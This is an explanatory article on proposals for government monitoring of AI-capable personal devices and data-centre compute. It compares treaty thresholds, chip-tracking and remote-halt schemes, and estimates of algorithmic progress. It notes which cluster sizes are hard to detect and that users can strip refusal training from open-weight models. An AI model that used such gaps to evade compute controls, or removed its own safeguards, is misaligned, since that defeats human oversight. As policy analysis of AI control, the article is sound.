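# Government monitoring of AI-capable personal devices: the proposals, the surveillance problem and unequal access to AI

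## What would it mean to monitor AI-capable personal devices?

Government monitoring of AI-capable personal devices means state oversight of personally owned computers, phones, consoles and graphics cards that are powerful enough to run artificial intelligence. The mildest form would be a register of who owns such hardware, and the strongest would have officials or their software read what people type into an AI model at home. No government is publicly known to run either kind of scheme for AI on personal devices. The idea grew out of debates about data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run the largest models, and most published plans cover only those. Personal devices enter the debate because they can now do some of the same work.

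### Compute, training and open-weight models

Compute is the processing power used to train or run an AI model. It is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as multiplying 1.5 by 2.25. The biggest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards*.

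Most of this arithmetic happens on GPUs, processors that do many calculations in parallel. Games use them to colour millions of pixels at once, and AI models use them to multiply very large tables of numbers, so one graphics card can do both jobs. An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, is a processor built for AI work in data centres. The overlap between games and AI causes much of the difficulty in monitoring personal devices, because a search for AI hardware in private homes would turn up many computers used for games.

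Training builds a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Inference runs the finished model, for instance when someone asks a chatbot to summarise a letter. The largest training runs require far more computation than inference. A desktop machine that performs 10^15 operations a second (one petaflop) would need about 3,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, even at its full advertised speed. For inference, as a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word. A model with nine billion parameters therefore needs roughly 18 billion operations per token, which is well within the same desktop's arithmetic capacity. People can also train small models at home. Delgado (2026), in *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access*, describes eight linked desktop machines training a model with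 about 900 million parameters. But a rule that covers only the largest training runs would in practice apply to data centres, and extending it to inference could affect almost anyone.

Open-weight models make inference at home possible, because anyone can download their parameters and run them on their own hardware. The nine-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 tested in *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama, 2026) is a file of about 5.6 gigabytes (GB), comparable to a long film in high definition. The developer cannot recall a model once someone has downloaded it. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work on this point, including the finding that users who can edit a model's parameters can remove its training to refuse harmful requests.

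### What different machines can run

Memory matters at least as much as speed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls inference "a memory-bound process". The processor has to fetch the model's parameters from memory for every token, so a model that does not fit in fast memory runs slowly or not at all. The 5.6 GB file above has been compressed by rounding each number, and uses about five bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 120 billion parameters takes up about 75 GB, plus some working space.

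According to *HARISSA* (2026), a paper on small local models, phones and ordinary laptops can run models with only a few billion parameters, which tend to fail on questions that need specialist knowledge or several steps of reasoning. In 2024, Microsoft required at least 16 GB of memory and 40 trillion operations a second for its "Copilot+" AI laptops.

Gaming cards vary widely in memory and price. Kampman (2026), in *Get the cheapest RTX 5070 around this Black Friday*, found a mid-range card with 12 GB of memory for $839. That is enough memory for a compressed model of 14 billion parameters. The top gaming card, the RTX 5090, has 32 GB, according to NVIDIA's specification page, *GeForce RTX 5090*. It once sold for under $2,000, but in mid-November 2026 prices at Newegg started at $6,599, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*.

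Manufacturers also sell desktops specifically for local AI. NVIDIA's DGX Spark launched at $3,999, but memory has become expensive, and *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases* (Funk, 2026) gives October prices of $4,999 with 64 GB and $6,995 with 128 GB. Apple's Mac Studio starts at $2,499, and its most expensive versions hold 512 GB, according to the company's announcement, quoted in *Mac Studio 2026* (Tsai, 2026).

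Data-centre hardware costs much more. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia’s GB300-powered DGX Station desktop tower listed for nearly $100,000 online* describes a tower with one data-centre-class chip, and a server commonly holds eight.

| Hardware | Price in US dollars, late 2026 | Memory | Advertised AI speed, operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone or ordinary laptop | From a few hundred | Often 8 to 16 GB | Tens of trillions |
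| Gaming graphics card | $839 (RTX 5070) to $6,599 (RTX 5090) | 12 to 32 GB | 3,352 trillion (RTX 5090) |
| Desktop for local AI | $4,999 to $6,995 (DGX Spark) | 64 to 128 GB | Up to 1,000 trillion |
| Data-centre server | Well over $100,000 | 640 GB (eight H100s) | About 32,000 trillion (eight H100s) |

The speeds in the table are only roughly comparable, because manufacturers quote them for arithmetic on heavily rounded numbers and the degree of rounding differs between products. Even so, the RTX 5090 is on paper more than three times as fast as the DGX Spark, but it cannot hold the 120-billion-parameter models that the Spark can hold in its 128 GB of memory. A rule based on speed alone would therefore rank a gaming card above a computer that NVIDIA sells for AI. A rule based on memory would also cover mid-range gaming cards if its limit were low enough to cover devices that can run a 14-billion-parameter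 model.

The categories also overlap. *Thin, Light and Built for Everything* (Rastogi, 2026) describes premium laptops with up to 128 GB of memory and one petaflop of computing performance, the same headline figures as the desktop. Machines can also be combined to run larger models. The largest open-weight models have hundreds of billions of parameters, too many for one DGX Spark, but Delgado reports that a cluster of eight can run Meta's Muse Spark Open. At October prices, those eight machines cost about $56,000, not including the network switch that joins them. That is a lot of money for a household, but a small company or a criminal group could easily afford it.

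### Why people run AI on their own machines

Most people use AI through a provider's website or app, which is easier and gives them a stronger model. Those who run their own model do so for reasons that would directly affect how they react to being monitored.

Lee and colleagues closely read 134 posts and 2,270 comments, dated from 2023 to early 2025, on r/LocalLLaMA, a large online forum for people who run models locally. Members wanted privacy and a model that kept working the same way whatever a company decided, and they liked to experiment. Some also wanted to get around what they saw as censorship by commercial providers. The study is good evidence that people have these motives, but weak evidence of how common each one is, because the forum's members are enthusiasts.

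Professional users give similar reasons. *Can AI interview?* (2026), a study of interviews that an AI conducts by text chat, used open-weight models because participants might disclose sensitive things and European data-protection law makes it awkward to send such material to a commercial provider. It also notes that a company can update or withdraw an online model without notice, which makes it impossible to repeat a study properly. The models ran on the researchers' own servers, but the same reasons apply to a laptop. A local model also works without an internet connection.

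Whether a personal device is cheaper than an online model depends on how much someone uses AI. *HARISSA* puts the price of a leading online model at $50 per million output tokens. At that rate, the price of a 128 GB DGX Spark would buy about 140 million tokens from a better model, more than a casual user is likely to need. The device can be cheaper for heavy users because a model run at home has no charge per token, an advantage that Walker (2026), in *NVIDIA RTX Spark Compact Desktops Out Now*, advertises for NVIDIA's own machines. People can also combine the two, using software Walker describes that handles everyday tasks on the device and passes harder ones to an online model.

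Governments worry that running a model locally frees people from a provider's rules. A novelist can use a local model to write a violent scene that an online model refuses to write, and someone who wants help with a crime can use one too. No company sees either request.

Running AI at home keeps a conversation away from the provider, but it can leave a record on the machine, where monitoring software could find it. Ibrahim and colleagues put a unique random marker in each prompt, let the model answer, and then searched the computer for the marker. They recovered prompts from memory after the model had finished, and they found that some popular applications save conversations to disk as plain text. On 4 July 2026 they also counted 32,723 installations of Ollama, a program for running local models, that anyone on the internet could reach. NCC Group's *Security Risks of AI Hardware for Personal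 and Edge Computing Devices* (2024), a report for Google, found that local processing can improve privacy but that the graphics hardware introduces security weaknesses.

### Four levels of oversight

The methods that a monitoring scheme might use come mostly from work on data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, survey ways for countries to check each other's compliance with an AI treaty: locating chips, recording what the chips do, classifying their work, and sending inspectors. The survey covers states monitoring large facilities, and it expects regulators to exclude chips that do not count as AI chips. In November 2024, they judged that the vast majority of the methods needed years of research first, and that physical access could often be used instead. That works for a data centre, but physical access to a device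 kept at home means searching the home.

Applied to personal devices, the same methods form a ladder of four levels, each more intrusive than the one before.

Level 1 is registration. A shop or buyer would report the sale of any device above some limit, and owners would report any resale. The authority would learn a name, an address, the hardware model and a date. It would not learn whether the owner plays games, edits video or runs AI. For most people, this is about what a retailer already knows from a delivery order, but a single national list would be a more attractive target for theft than thousands of separate sales records.

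Level 2 consists of location checks. Scher and Thiergart describe a version for AI chips in which the chip exchanges signals with servers in known places, and the delay limits how far away it can be. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds puts the chip no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. That may be enough to show whether a chip has left the country, and they consider it an advantage that the method might reveal only a general location. But a laptop travels with its owner, unlike a chip installed in a data centre, so repeated checks would build up a rough record of the owner's travel and of when the machine was online. The checks would also fail whenever the machine was offline, and working offline is one of the reasons people run local models.

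At level 3 the authority checks what kind of work the device does. It might measure power use, hours of heavy calculation or traffic between linked machines, and use these to infer whether the owner is playing a game, running a model or training one. Scher and Thiergart think it would be hard to classify work from power use alone when the operator is a government trying to cheat. The work of an ordinary owner who isn't trying to hide anything should be easier to classify. Even if the log recorded no content, it would show when someone is awake and at home, how much they use AI, and perhaps which model they run.

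At Level 4, the authority would inspect the content on a device: prompts, answers, files and the models themselves. It would learn what a person asked about an illness, a marriage or an employer, along with anything illegal. This is the only level at which it could distinguish a novelist from a criminal, since both may own the same graphics card and run the same model for the same number of hours.

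Levels 3 and 4 are harder to separate in a home than in a data centre. One method in the survey attaches a secure processor to an AI chip and compares the contents of the chip's memory with the work the operator declared. Scher and Thiergart want this done without leaking sensitive information. On a personal computer, that memory is where Ibrahim and colleagues found people's prompts, so a scheme meant to check only the type of work could end up handling the conversations as well.

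## Who has proposed it, and where do their plans draw the line?

None of the plans described here would have a government monitor ordinary laptops, phones or gaming computers today. But some would affect a hobbyist with a room full of graphics cards, and two of the plans allow for restrictions on consumer hardware later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made a case for much wider surveillance, but his argument is about dangerous technologies in general, and he proposes no threshold for monitoring computers.

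In 2018, well before ChatGPT, Miles Brundage and colleagues asked in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* whether an effort to track AI hardware should include game consoles. Consoles contain GPUs, but millions of people buy them only to play games.

### A pause switch for industrial hardware

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would exempt consumer hardware. In *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025), he described a "soft pause" that would cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two if AI seemed about to become uncontrollable. He meant it as a fallback in case making companies legally liable for harm proved too weak.

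Each industrial AI machine would contain a secure chip that lets the machine keep running only if it receives three digital signatures every week, each from a different international body. A digital signature is a short piece of data that only the holder of a secret key can produce but any machine can check. The same signatures would work for every machine in the world, so the signers could only let all the machines run or stop them all, and couldn't switch off one company or exempt one army.

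This design collects very little information. A machine must receive the signatures but doesn't have to report its location or activity, so the scheme falls outside the four levels of oversight described earlier. It would still let three organisations stop a computer that someone else owns, so it matters whether the scheme could spread to homes.

Buterin expects inconvenience to create pressure against extending the scheme to consumer hardware. A data centre is always online, but a laptop's owner would have to connect it once a week or it would stop working. This inconvenience seems a weak safeguard, because most personal computers already go online far more often than that, and their owners would probably never notice the check. It would annoy only the small group of people who deliberately work offline. The all-or-nothing signatures are better protection, since a government could not use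 them to single out a person it disliked.

### Limits counted in H100s

Other plans let individuals own a limited amount of AI hardware without monitoring. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), believe that building superintelligence (AI much better than humans at every mental task) with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. On the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that preventing this means limiting how many advanced chips a person may own. They suggest making it illegal to have "more than (say) eight unmonitored H100 GPUs from 2024". They estimate that nine would cost at least $270,000.

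They write "(say)" because they don't claim to know that nine chips are dangerous. They argue that a limit set too low would stop a few people from pursuing interesting projects, while one set too high would lead to everyone's death. The same reasoning would support a limit of four or one just as well as eight, unless someone also counts what the people affected by a lower limit would lose. It also depends heavily on accepting their view of the danger. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely would want evidence that nine H100s could do serious harm.

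Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) worked out a more detailed version in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They also work at MIRI, so their plan isn't independent support for the idea. They propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would ban clusters "greater than 16 H100-equivalents" outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

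The agreement would also restrict training by its size:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, a training run would need no approval.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, it would need approval and monitoring.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, it would be illegal.

These thresholds are low by current standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that training gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model that fits on a 128 GB desktop, took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the proposed legal maximum. They would preserve access to current AI that is safe but ban some research into better methods. They regard monitoring consumer computers as morally undesirable.

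Notes to a draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* use the same figures and explain why the line is at 16. At half their full speed, which the notes call realistic but optimistic, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. So an undeclared cluster of this size could easily reach the lower threshold, but reaching the upper one would be impractical.

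The other reason is that small clusters are hard to find. According to the notes, a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to detect, and one with 10,000 probably is too. It is unclear how easy detection would be at 1,000 chips, and below 100 it may become "quite difficult". The drafters chose 16 partly because a lower limit would be harder to enforce, although they would let the treaty's inspectorate reduce it to eight if necessary.

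They expect little effect on hobbyists, since very few individuals own that many H100s. Nobody would cross the line "by having a few old gaming consoles laying around", which more or less answers the question from 2018. The consequences of crossing it would be substantial, though. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger data centre and use it remotely. The notes describe this as not too onerous because so many people already rent computers in the cloud, but it would defeat the purpose for someone who bought the hardware to keep their work at home.

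The draft treaty also has a lower, less conspicuous limit. Governments would have to make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, in case someone built a cluster from chips bought separately. The drafters considered formal registration of all such chips but left it out because they didn't expect many to be unaccounted for. If gaming cards counted, this provision would come closest to affecting ordinary customers.

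### How many gaming cards is that?

An H100's advertised speed is only about 1.2 times that of an RTX 5090, the top gaming card. But NVIDIA quotes the gaming card's speed for four-bit numbers and the H100's for eight-bit numbers, and halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed. Allowing for that, an H100 is about 2.4 times as fast. It also has 2.5 times as much memory (80 GB compared with 32 GB).

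| Limit | RTX 5090s with the same advertised speed | Same speed, adjusted to eight bits | Same total memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | About 10 | About 19 | 20 |
| 16 H100s | About 19 | About 38 | 40 |

These cards cost $6,599 each in November 2026, so 20 would cost about $132,000 and 40 about $264,000. Twenty cards would also draw about 11.5 kilowatts at full load, more than six ordinary American wall circuits can supply. Even a household with three gaming computers is far below either limit.

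But three cards would exceed one H100-equivalent, the level at which governments would watch sales under the draft treaty. The training thresholds could apply even to a single card. If it ran at half speed, as the notes assume, one RTX 5090 would reach 10^22 FLOP in about nine months. In practice it would take longer, but a determined hobbyist could in principle carry out a training run that legally needed approval, on a machine too small for anyone to monitor. The drafters seem to accept this gap, as they think training at this scale probably poses minimal risk.

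The limits also have little effect on inference. The cluster of eight DGX Sparks mentioned earlier can run one of the largest open-weight models, yet it is only as fast as one or two H100s. Its owner could run that model all day without coming close to the limit of eight H100s, let alone 16. The rules would restrict what people can build but do little to stop a criminal from downloading a finished model and using it.

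The book's online material described H100s as typically tens to thousands of times better at AI work than standard computers, based on a comparison with consumer CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. Critics objected that this made the rule sound more remote from consumers than it was, because the first consumer products it would affect are graphics cards. A contributor to the material largely conceded the point and thought an H100 was probably less than ten times better than a top gaming card. The contributor still defended the comparison with ordinary computers as a guide to what people would lose under a treaty, arguing that losing the best gaming cards would be tolerable but losing laptops would not. The contributor also expected desktop graphics cards sold for AI to count as AI chips, but wanted a technical body to settle the definition.

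The critics are right about who would be affected first, but a conversion based on speed and memory can exaggerate what gaming cards can do. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that chips in a large training run must constantly exchange results, so delays and limited memory make many small chips much less useful than their combined speed suggests. The largest successful training run spread over different locations has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of the leading models, and it used AI chips. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a report from the AI policy think tank IAPS, found that some gaming GPUs suit some of the heavy workloads that data-centre GPUs handle and could substitute for them. Both can be true, because forty gaming cards are a poor substitute for 16 H100s in training one large model but a much better one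 for work that each card can do on its own.

Readers of Astral Codex Ten argued about whether a law could separate AI chips from other chips. Some pointed out that AI and graphics use the same kind of mathematics, and predicted that manufacturers would design chips to fall just below any limit, which regulators would then have to lower. Others replied that laws draw arbitrary lines all the time. For example, American food regulators allow apple butter with an average of three rodent hairs per 100 grams but object to four. That is a fair answer to the complaint that any line would be arbitrary, but it doesn't address chipmakers' incentive to design around the limit, because apple butter producers don't profit from extra rodent hairs.

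A more serious problem is that a fixed limit affecting almost nobody in 2026 could affect many enthusiasts by 2036 as computing power gets cheaper. One reader had built a home computer from old server parts, which become affordable as data centres replace them, and feared that a rule aimed at today's industrial hardware would eventually cover machines like that. According to *Astral Codex Ten*, the price of computing power falls by 30% a year. If that continued, the equivalent of eight H100s, about $240,000 at $30,000 each, would cost less than $7,000 after ten years, roughly the price of an RTX 5090 now. Graphics-card prices have risen recently, so the trend isn't reliable, and a treaty that restricted chip production might slow it further.

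### Plan A: no licence, but perhaps a cap

Plan A explicitly addresses growth in consumer hardware. The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, published it in July 2026 as *AI 2040*. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

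Most of its hardware rules apply to industry. Chip factories, the companies that buy AI chips and the data centres that house them would register with the government and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell the chips. Either country would eventually be able to halt the chips remotely. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a system in which factories send chips only to licensed customers, and gives the group's estimate that governments could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips.

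Plan A would not require a licence for ordinary computers and phones. According to *Astral Codex Ten*, whose author Scott Alexander supports the plan and co-wrote the group's previous scenario, Plan A puts the consumer hardware needed to train one leading model at 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. Nobody could assemble that many devices in secret. But if production grew very quickly, perhaps because AI had transformed the economy, someone might be able to obtain the same computing power without attracting attention.

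The plan therefore has a reserve measure, for use if production of consumer hardware seems likely to reach about twice its current level. Governments could then limit total production and let manufacturers buy and sell permits for a share of it ("cap-and-trade"). Alternatively, manufacturers could redesign consumer chips so that they can't train AI. Governments could also combine the two approaches by capping only the chips that haven't been redesigned.

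Neither measure would require the government to know who owns a computer or what they do with it. The authorities would deal with manufacturers, and customers would just pay more, though how much more is unclear. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review, quotes the scenario's figures for a related cap on robots and industrial computing, under which a permit for one robot costs about $200,000 in 2032. That figure shows how expensive permits can become when demand is far above a cap, but it can't be used to estimate the price of a laptop.

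*Astral Codex Ten* suggests that without an economic explosion "maybe we can skip the second one", meaning the reserve tax on consumer hardware. But the same article expects consumer hardware to reach twice its current level in the mid-2030s at ordinary rates of growth, several years before the plan's restrictions on superintelligence are due to end. If governments applied the doubling trigger literally, buyers would probably face a cap or redesigned chips even if the economy grew normally.

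Redesigned chips worry some readers more than higher prices do. One objected to hardware that "controls what I can and cannot do on my own computer". Others doubted that such hardware was possible, because a chip that is bad at AI arithmetic may also be bad at graphics. The strongest candidate is a chip that can run models but not train them efficiently, an idea that has already appeared in technical work on AI agreements. An owner could still talk privately with a local model, but would lose the freedom to train or substantially modify one.

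Plan A would also stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030. Nobody would search personal computers for existing models, so people could keep running those they had already downloaded. *Astral Codex Ten* calls the ban a real loss of freedom but argues that it has nothing to do with surveillance, because new models would stop appearing once companies stopped making them.

Critics accuse Plan A of enabling surveillance, but the main exchange on this point is about data centres. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy, objected to "network taps", devices that let inspectors check the data moving between machines, and complained that the inspection system would detect cheating on the deal without preventing abuse by the state. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, AI Futures Project replied that the American government can already see inside data centres whenever it wants,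 and that the taps would let the public and other countries see too. This reply works reasonably well for a handful of giant companies but not for personal devices, because people would not be reassured to learn that foreign governments, as well as their own, could inspect their laptops.

This plan would affect hobbyists who use second-hand server parts. *Astral Codex Ten* reassures readers that a device costing less than $40,000 doesn't contain an H100, but $40,000 is the price of a new one. A used H100 would still be an AI chip when it became cheap enough for a home workstation, and under the resale rules the seller would need the government's permission to sell it.

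### A list that includes consumer monitoring

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a July 2025 workshop paper by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, contains the most direct reference to monitoring personal devices. It lists measures that governments could use to stop dangerous AI development, including data centre inspections and location tracking built into chips, which a US bill, the Chip Security Act, would require for certain exports. Another measure, "Monitor or restrict consumer compute", would "limit sales of consumer compute", such as personal computers and gaming GPUs, and "potentially mandate monitoring for certain hardware".

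Barnett and colleagues list this measure in a catalogue but don't recommend it as a general policy. They rate its technological readiness as low, meaning that it lacks even working prototypes or that nobody has defined important parts of it. They rate hardware that can only run models, the idea behind Plan A's redesigned chips, as medium, meaning that it would take significant effort to put into practice.

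They come closer to endorsing such monitoring in one of their own plans, "Last-minute Wake-up", in which governments act only after AI has become very advanced and caused substantial harm. "Hopefully, consumer computers would be exempt", they write, but they allow exceptions if sufficiently advanced models have already spread, or if dangerous activities have come to need very little compute, for instance because of better algorithms. They don't define "sufficiently advanced" or say how little compute counts as "very low", so a government would decide when the exemption ended, whereas Plan A's trigger is a number that outsiders could check.

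They argue more broadly that acting early would keep governments out of people's homes. Once people are using dangerous AI, they expect control to need much more invasive measures, if it is possible at all, so they prefer to oversee a small number of chip factories and data centres now. Someone who dislikes surveillance could coherently support controls on data centres for this reason. But if those controls came too late, the same reasoning would support controls on personal devices. Four months later, the same three people helped write the draft agreement that rejects consumer monitoring on moral grounds. The two positions are compatible only as long as neither exception applies.

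| Plan | Hardware covered | Level of oversight | Treatment of personal devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buterin's soft pause | Industrial AI hardware | Outside the four levels: weekly permission to run, with no reporting | Exempt |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | More than about eight H100s per person | Monitoring, with no level specified for individuals | No monitoring below the limit, roughly 20 top gaming cards |
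| Draft agreement, Scher and colleagues | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Levels 1 to 3, in monitored facilities | No monitoring below the limit, but training above 10^22 FLOP needs approval |
| Plan A, AI Futures Project | AI chips, their factories and data centres | Levels 1 to 3, for industry | No licence; production permits or redesigned chips if output heads towards twice its current level |
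| Last-minute Wake-up, Barnett and colleagues | AI compute worldwide | Levels 1 to 3, mainly in data centres | Exempt if possible, unless advanced models have spread or dangerous AI needs very little compute |

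## Why might controls on data centres stop being enough?

Barnett and colleagues' "Last-minute Wake-up" plan would exempt consumer computers unless dangerous AI came to need very little compute or sufficiently advanced models had already spread. The first exception corresponds to people training dangerous AI at home, and the second to people downloading a finished model and running it. Training at home is much harder, and estimates of when it might become possible differ by years. Running a downloaded model is already easy, but it is unclear whether any model that fits on a personal device would be dangerous enough to justify monitoring the device's owner.

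### The shrinking threshold

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, sets out the argument about training. It goes roughly like this:

1. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs. Anyone who wants to build one needs a large data centre, which a government can find.
2. Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given capability every year.
3. A training run that was once too big for a small, unmonitored cluster eventually fits on one. To keep blocking it, regulators have to lower the limit and watch smaller clusters.
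4. If this continues, a single consumer GPU could one day train a catastrophically dangerous model. By then, Barnett thinks, controls based on compute would probably be unworkable.

He rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, presumably because nobody can unlearn a published method.

Hardly anyone in this debate disputes that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability is falling, but published estimates of the rate range from threefold to 60-fold a year.

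### Why the estimates differ so much

If progress is threefold a year, training a model of fixed ability takes a third as much compute each year as it did the year before. If progress is 60-fold a year, the compute needed halves about every two months.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) is the source of the high figure and cites a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues for the low one. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, has published two figures in between. One comes from its index of model capabilities, and the other is a best guess in *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

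| Estimate | Yearly fall in training compute for the same capability | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | About 3 times | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 |
| Epoch AI, capabilities index | About 6 times | Leading models |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times (80% range: 2 to 50) | All training |
| MIRI, median of its results | 16 times | Catching up, 2023 to 2025 |
| MIRI, weighted average of its results | About 60 times | Catching up, 2023 to 2025 |

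The estimates differ partly because they cover different stages of training. Ho and colleagues looked only at pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. MIRI's figures also include post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and to reason, which have contributed a lot to the abilities of recent models.

The higher figures also measure something different from progress at the frontier, which is how much further the leading companies can get with the same compute. They measure how much less compute someone needs to repeat what a leader has already done, which MIRI calls catch-up. Catching up can be quicker because followers know the goal is achievable and can train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. In an early example given by Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of an older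 language model, BERT, and took only 3% of the compute used to train BERT.

The fastest estimates fit best if controls on data centres have already failed and someone has trained a dangerous model, because a hobbyist training at home could then catch up by using distillation to copy it. If the controls had stopped everyone from training the first dangerous model, the hobbyist would have nothing to distil, and a slower rate would be the better guide.

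The data are also thin. MIRI picks a score on an index of benchmarks, finds the models that reached it with the least compute so far, and measures how quickly that minimum fell. At one score it fell by a factor of about 2 a year, based on releases five weeks apart. At another it fell by a factor of nearly 30,000 a year, based on releases within seven months. A reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that this spread showed the method was unreliable, and blamed two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had supposedly used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Dropping both models changed the results only from 60 and 16 times a year to 44 and 16, and the reader withdrew that part of the criticism. The reader still thought the estimate was too high, partly because newer models are more likely to be tuned to do well on benchmarks,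 but agreed that 3 times a year was too low for catch-up progress. MIRI forecast 20 times for the following year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

Epoch AI's article gives an even less certain estimate. The estimates it collected range from 1.1 to 300 times a year once their error bars are included, and its author says that the best guess of 10 could change from day to day. One of the author's papers assumed that all companies have equally good methods at any given time, and a critic showed that correcting this might make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. Still, a simpler comparison suggests that progress is fast. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does much better on a standard exam-style benchmark, which works out at 2 to 5 times a year.

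Some improvements help large training runs more than small ones. Epoch AI describes experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If much of the measured progress comes from methods like this, a home computer would benefit less from it than a data centre does. The experiments were tiny, though, and applying their results to real training runs means extrapolating to about 100,000 times as much computation.

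### One graphics card for one year

Suppose a graphics card sustains 10^14 FLOP per second. Running nonstop for a year, or about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, it would perform about 3.15 × 10^21 FLOP. A training run that takes 10^24 FLOP today needs about 317 times as much computation.

If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, the run will fit on the card in log(317) ÷ log(r) years. That is a little over five years if r is 3, and about one and a half if r is 60. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, roughly the size of the biggest in 2025, 31,700 replaces 317 in the formula.

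| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until a 10^24 FLOP run fits | Years until a 10^26 FLOP run fits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8.3 | 15.0 |
| 3 times | 5.2 | 9.4 |
| 6 times | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| 10 times | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 60 times | 1.4 | 2.5 |

The card's speed affects the date less than one might expect. The earlier comparison with H100s, which used an optimistic assumption, put an RTX 5090 at about four times the speed used here. That would bring the date forward by about 15 months at a rate of 3 times a year, and by about four months at 60 times a year. Falling hardware prices would also shorten the wait. If computing power kept getting 30% cheaper each year, someone with a fixed budget would wait about four years instead of five at the slowest published rate.

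The calculation's omissions are more important, and the most obvious is memory. Training usually takes around 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the card has to store extra information for adjusting each one. A 32 GB card can therefore train a model of at most about two billion parameters, unless its owner accepts a much slower process that moves data on and off the card. Models of that size struggle with the specialist questions a would-be bomb-maker or virus-maker would need answered. Better methods might fix this, but there is a limit to how much knowledge a small model can hold.

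A hobbyist would also have to find good training data, buy it, or generate it with someone else's stronger model. Epoch AI thinks that much of what people call algorithmic progress is really better training data, and companies spend billions of dollars on it. The calculation also assumes no mistakes. Real developers run many experiments before the final training run, and the owner of a single card would learn only after a year whether the attempt had worked.

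The argument also depends on progress continuing at the same rate whatever governments do. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports research suggesting that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. If that is still true, strict limits on data centres would slow the progress that is supposed to make those limits insufficient.

The calculation doesn't show that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is dangerous. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from China, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP according to Scher and colleagues, and anyone has been able to download it since early 2025. A model trained with the same compute in 2030 will be more capable, but Scher and colleagues admit that "nobody knows" what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. If that scale is ten times larger than assumed, home computers would reach it about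 two years later at the rate of 3 times a year, or about seven months later at 60 times a year. The table therefore can't give a date for when home computers become a threat, but it does show that a limit that looks safe for a decade under one published estimate could fail within three years under another.

### Pooling phones and computers

One graphics card is an extreme case. People could also combine many devices, as volunteers already do for some scientific projects. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that training one frontier model this way would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers. That is 350 to 700 million devices if about seven billion are in use.

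This is reassuring for now, but the number of devices needed will fall as training requires less compute. If the compute needed for the same model fell threefold each year for five years, roughly 1.5 to 3 million devices would be enough. Criminals have assembled networks of hijacked computers on that scale, but used them for much simpler work, such as sending spam. Coordinating a training run over home internet connections is far more difficult.

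Barnett points out that both companies and smaller groups keep publishing research on training AI across separate sites. If this becomes practical, he suggests, governments could limit the total memory in an unmonitored cluster, or lower the maximum size of such a cluster, which he says would make tracking more intrusive. They could also ask internet providers to look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, although a skilled group might disguise them. This search would involve examining ordinary customers' traffic, so concern about training could lead to some monitoring of individuals long before a single card could train anything dangerous.

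### Downloading is quicker than training

None of this effort is necessary if somebody else has already trained the model. A company may use tens of thousands of chips to train it, but the finished model is a file that a few chips can run. Barnett puts the parameters of the top open-weight models at around one terabyte (1,000 GB). Such a model would fit on sixteen H100s, which have 1,280 GB of memory in total, and the draft agreement leaves a cluster of that size unmonitored.

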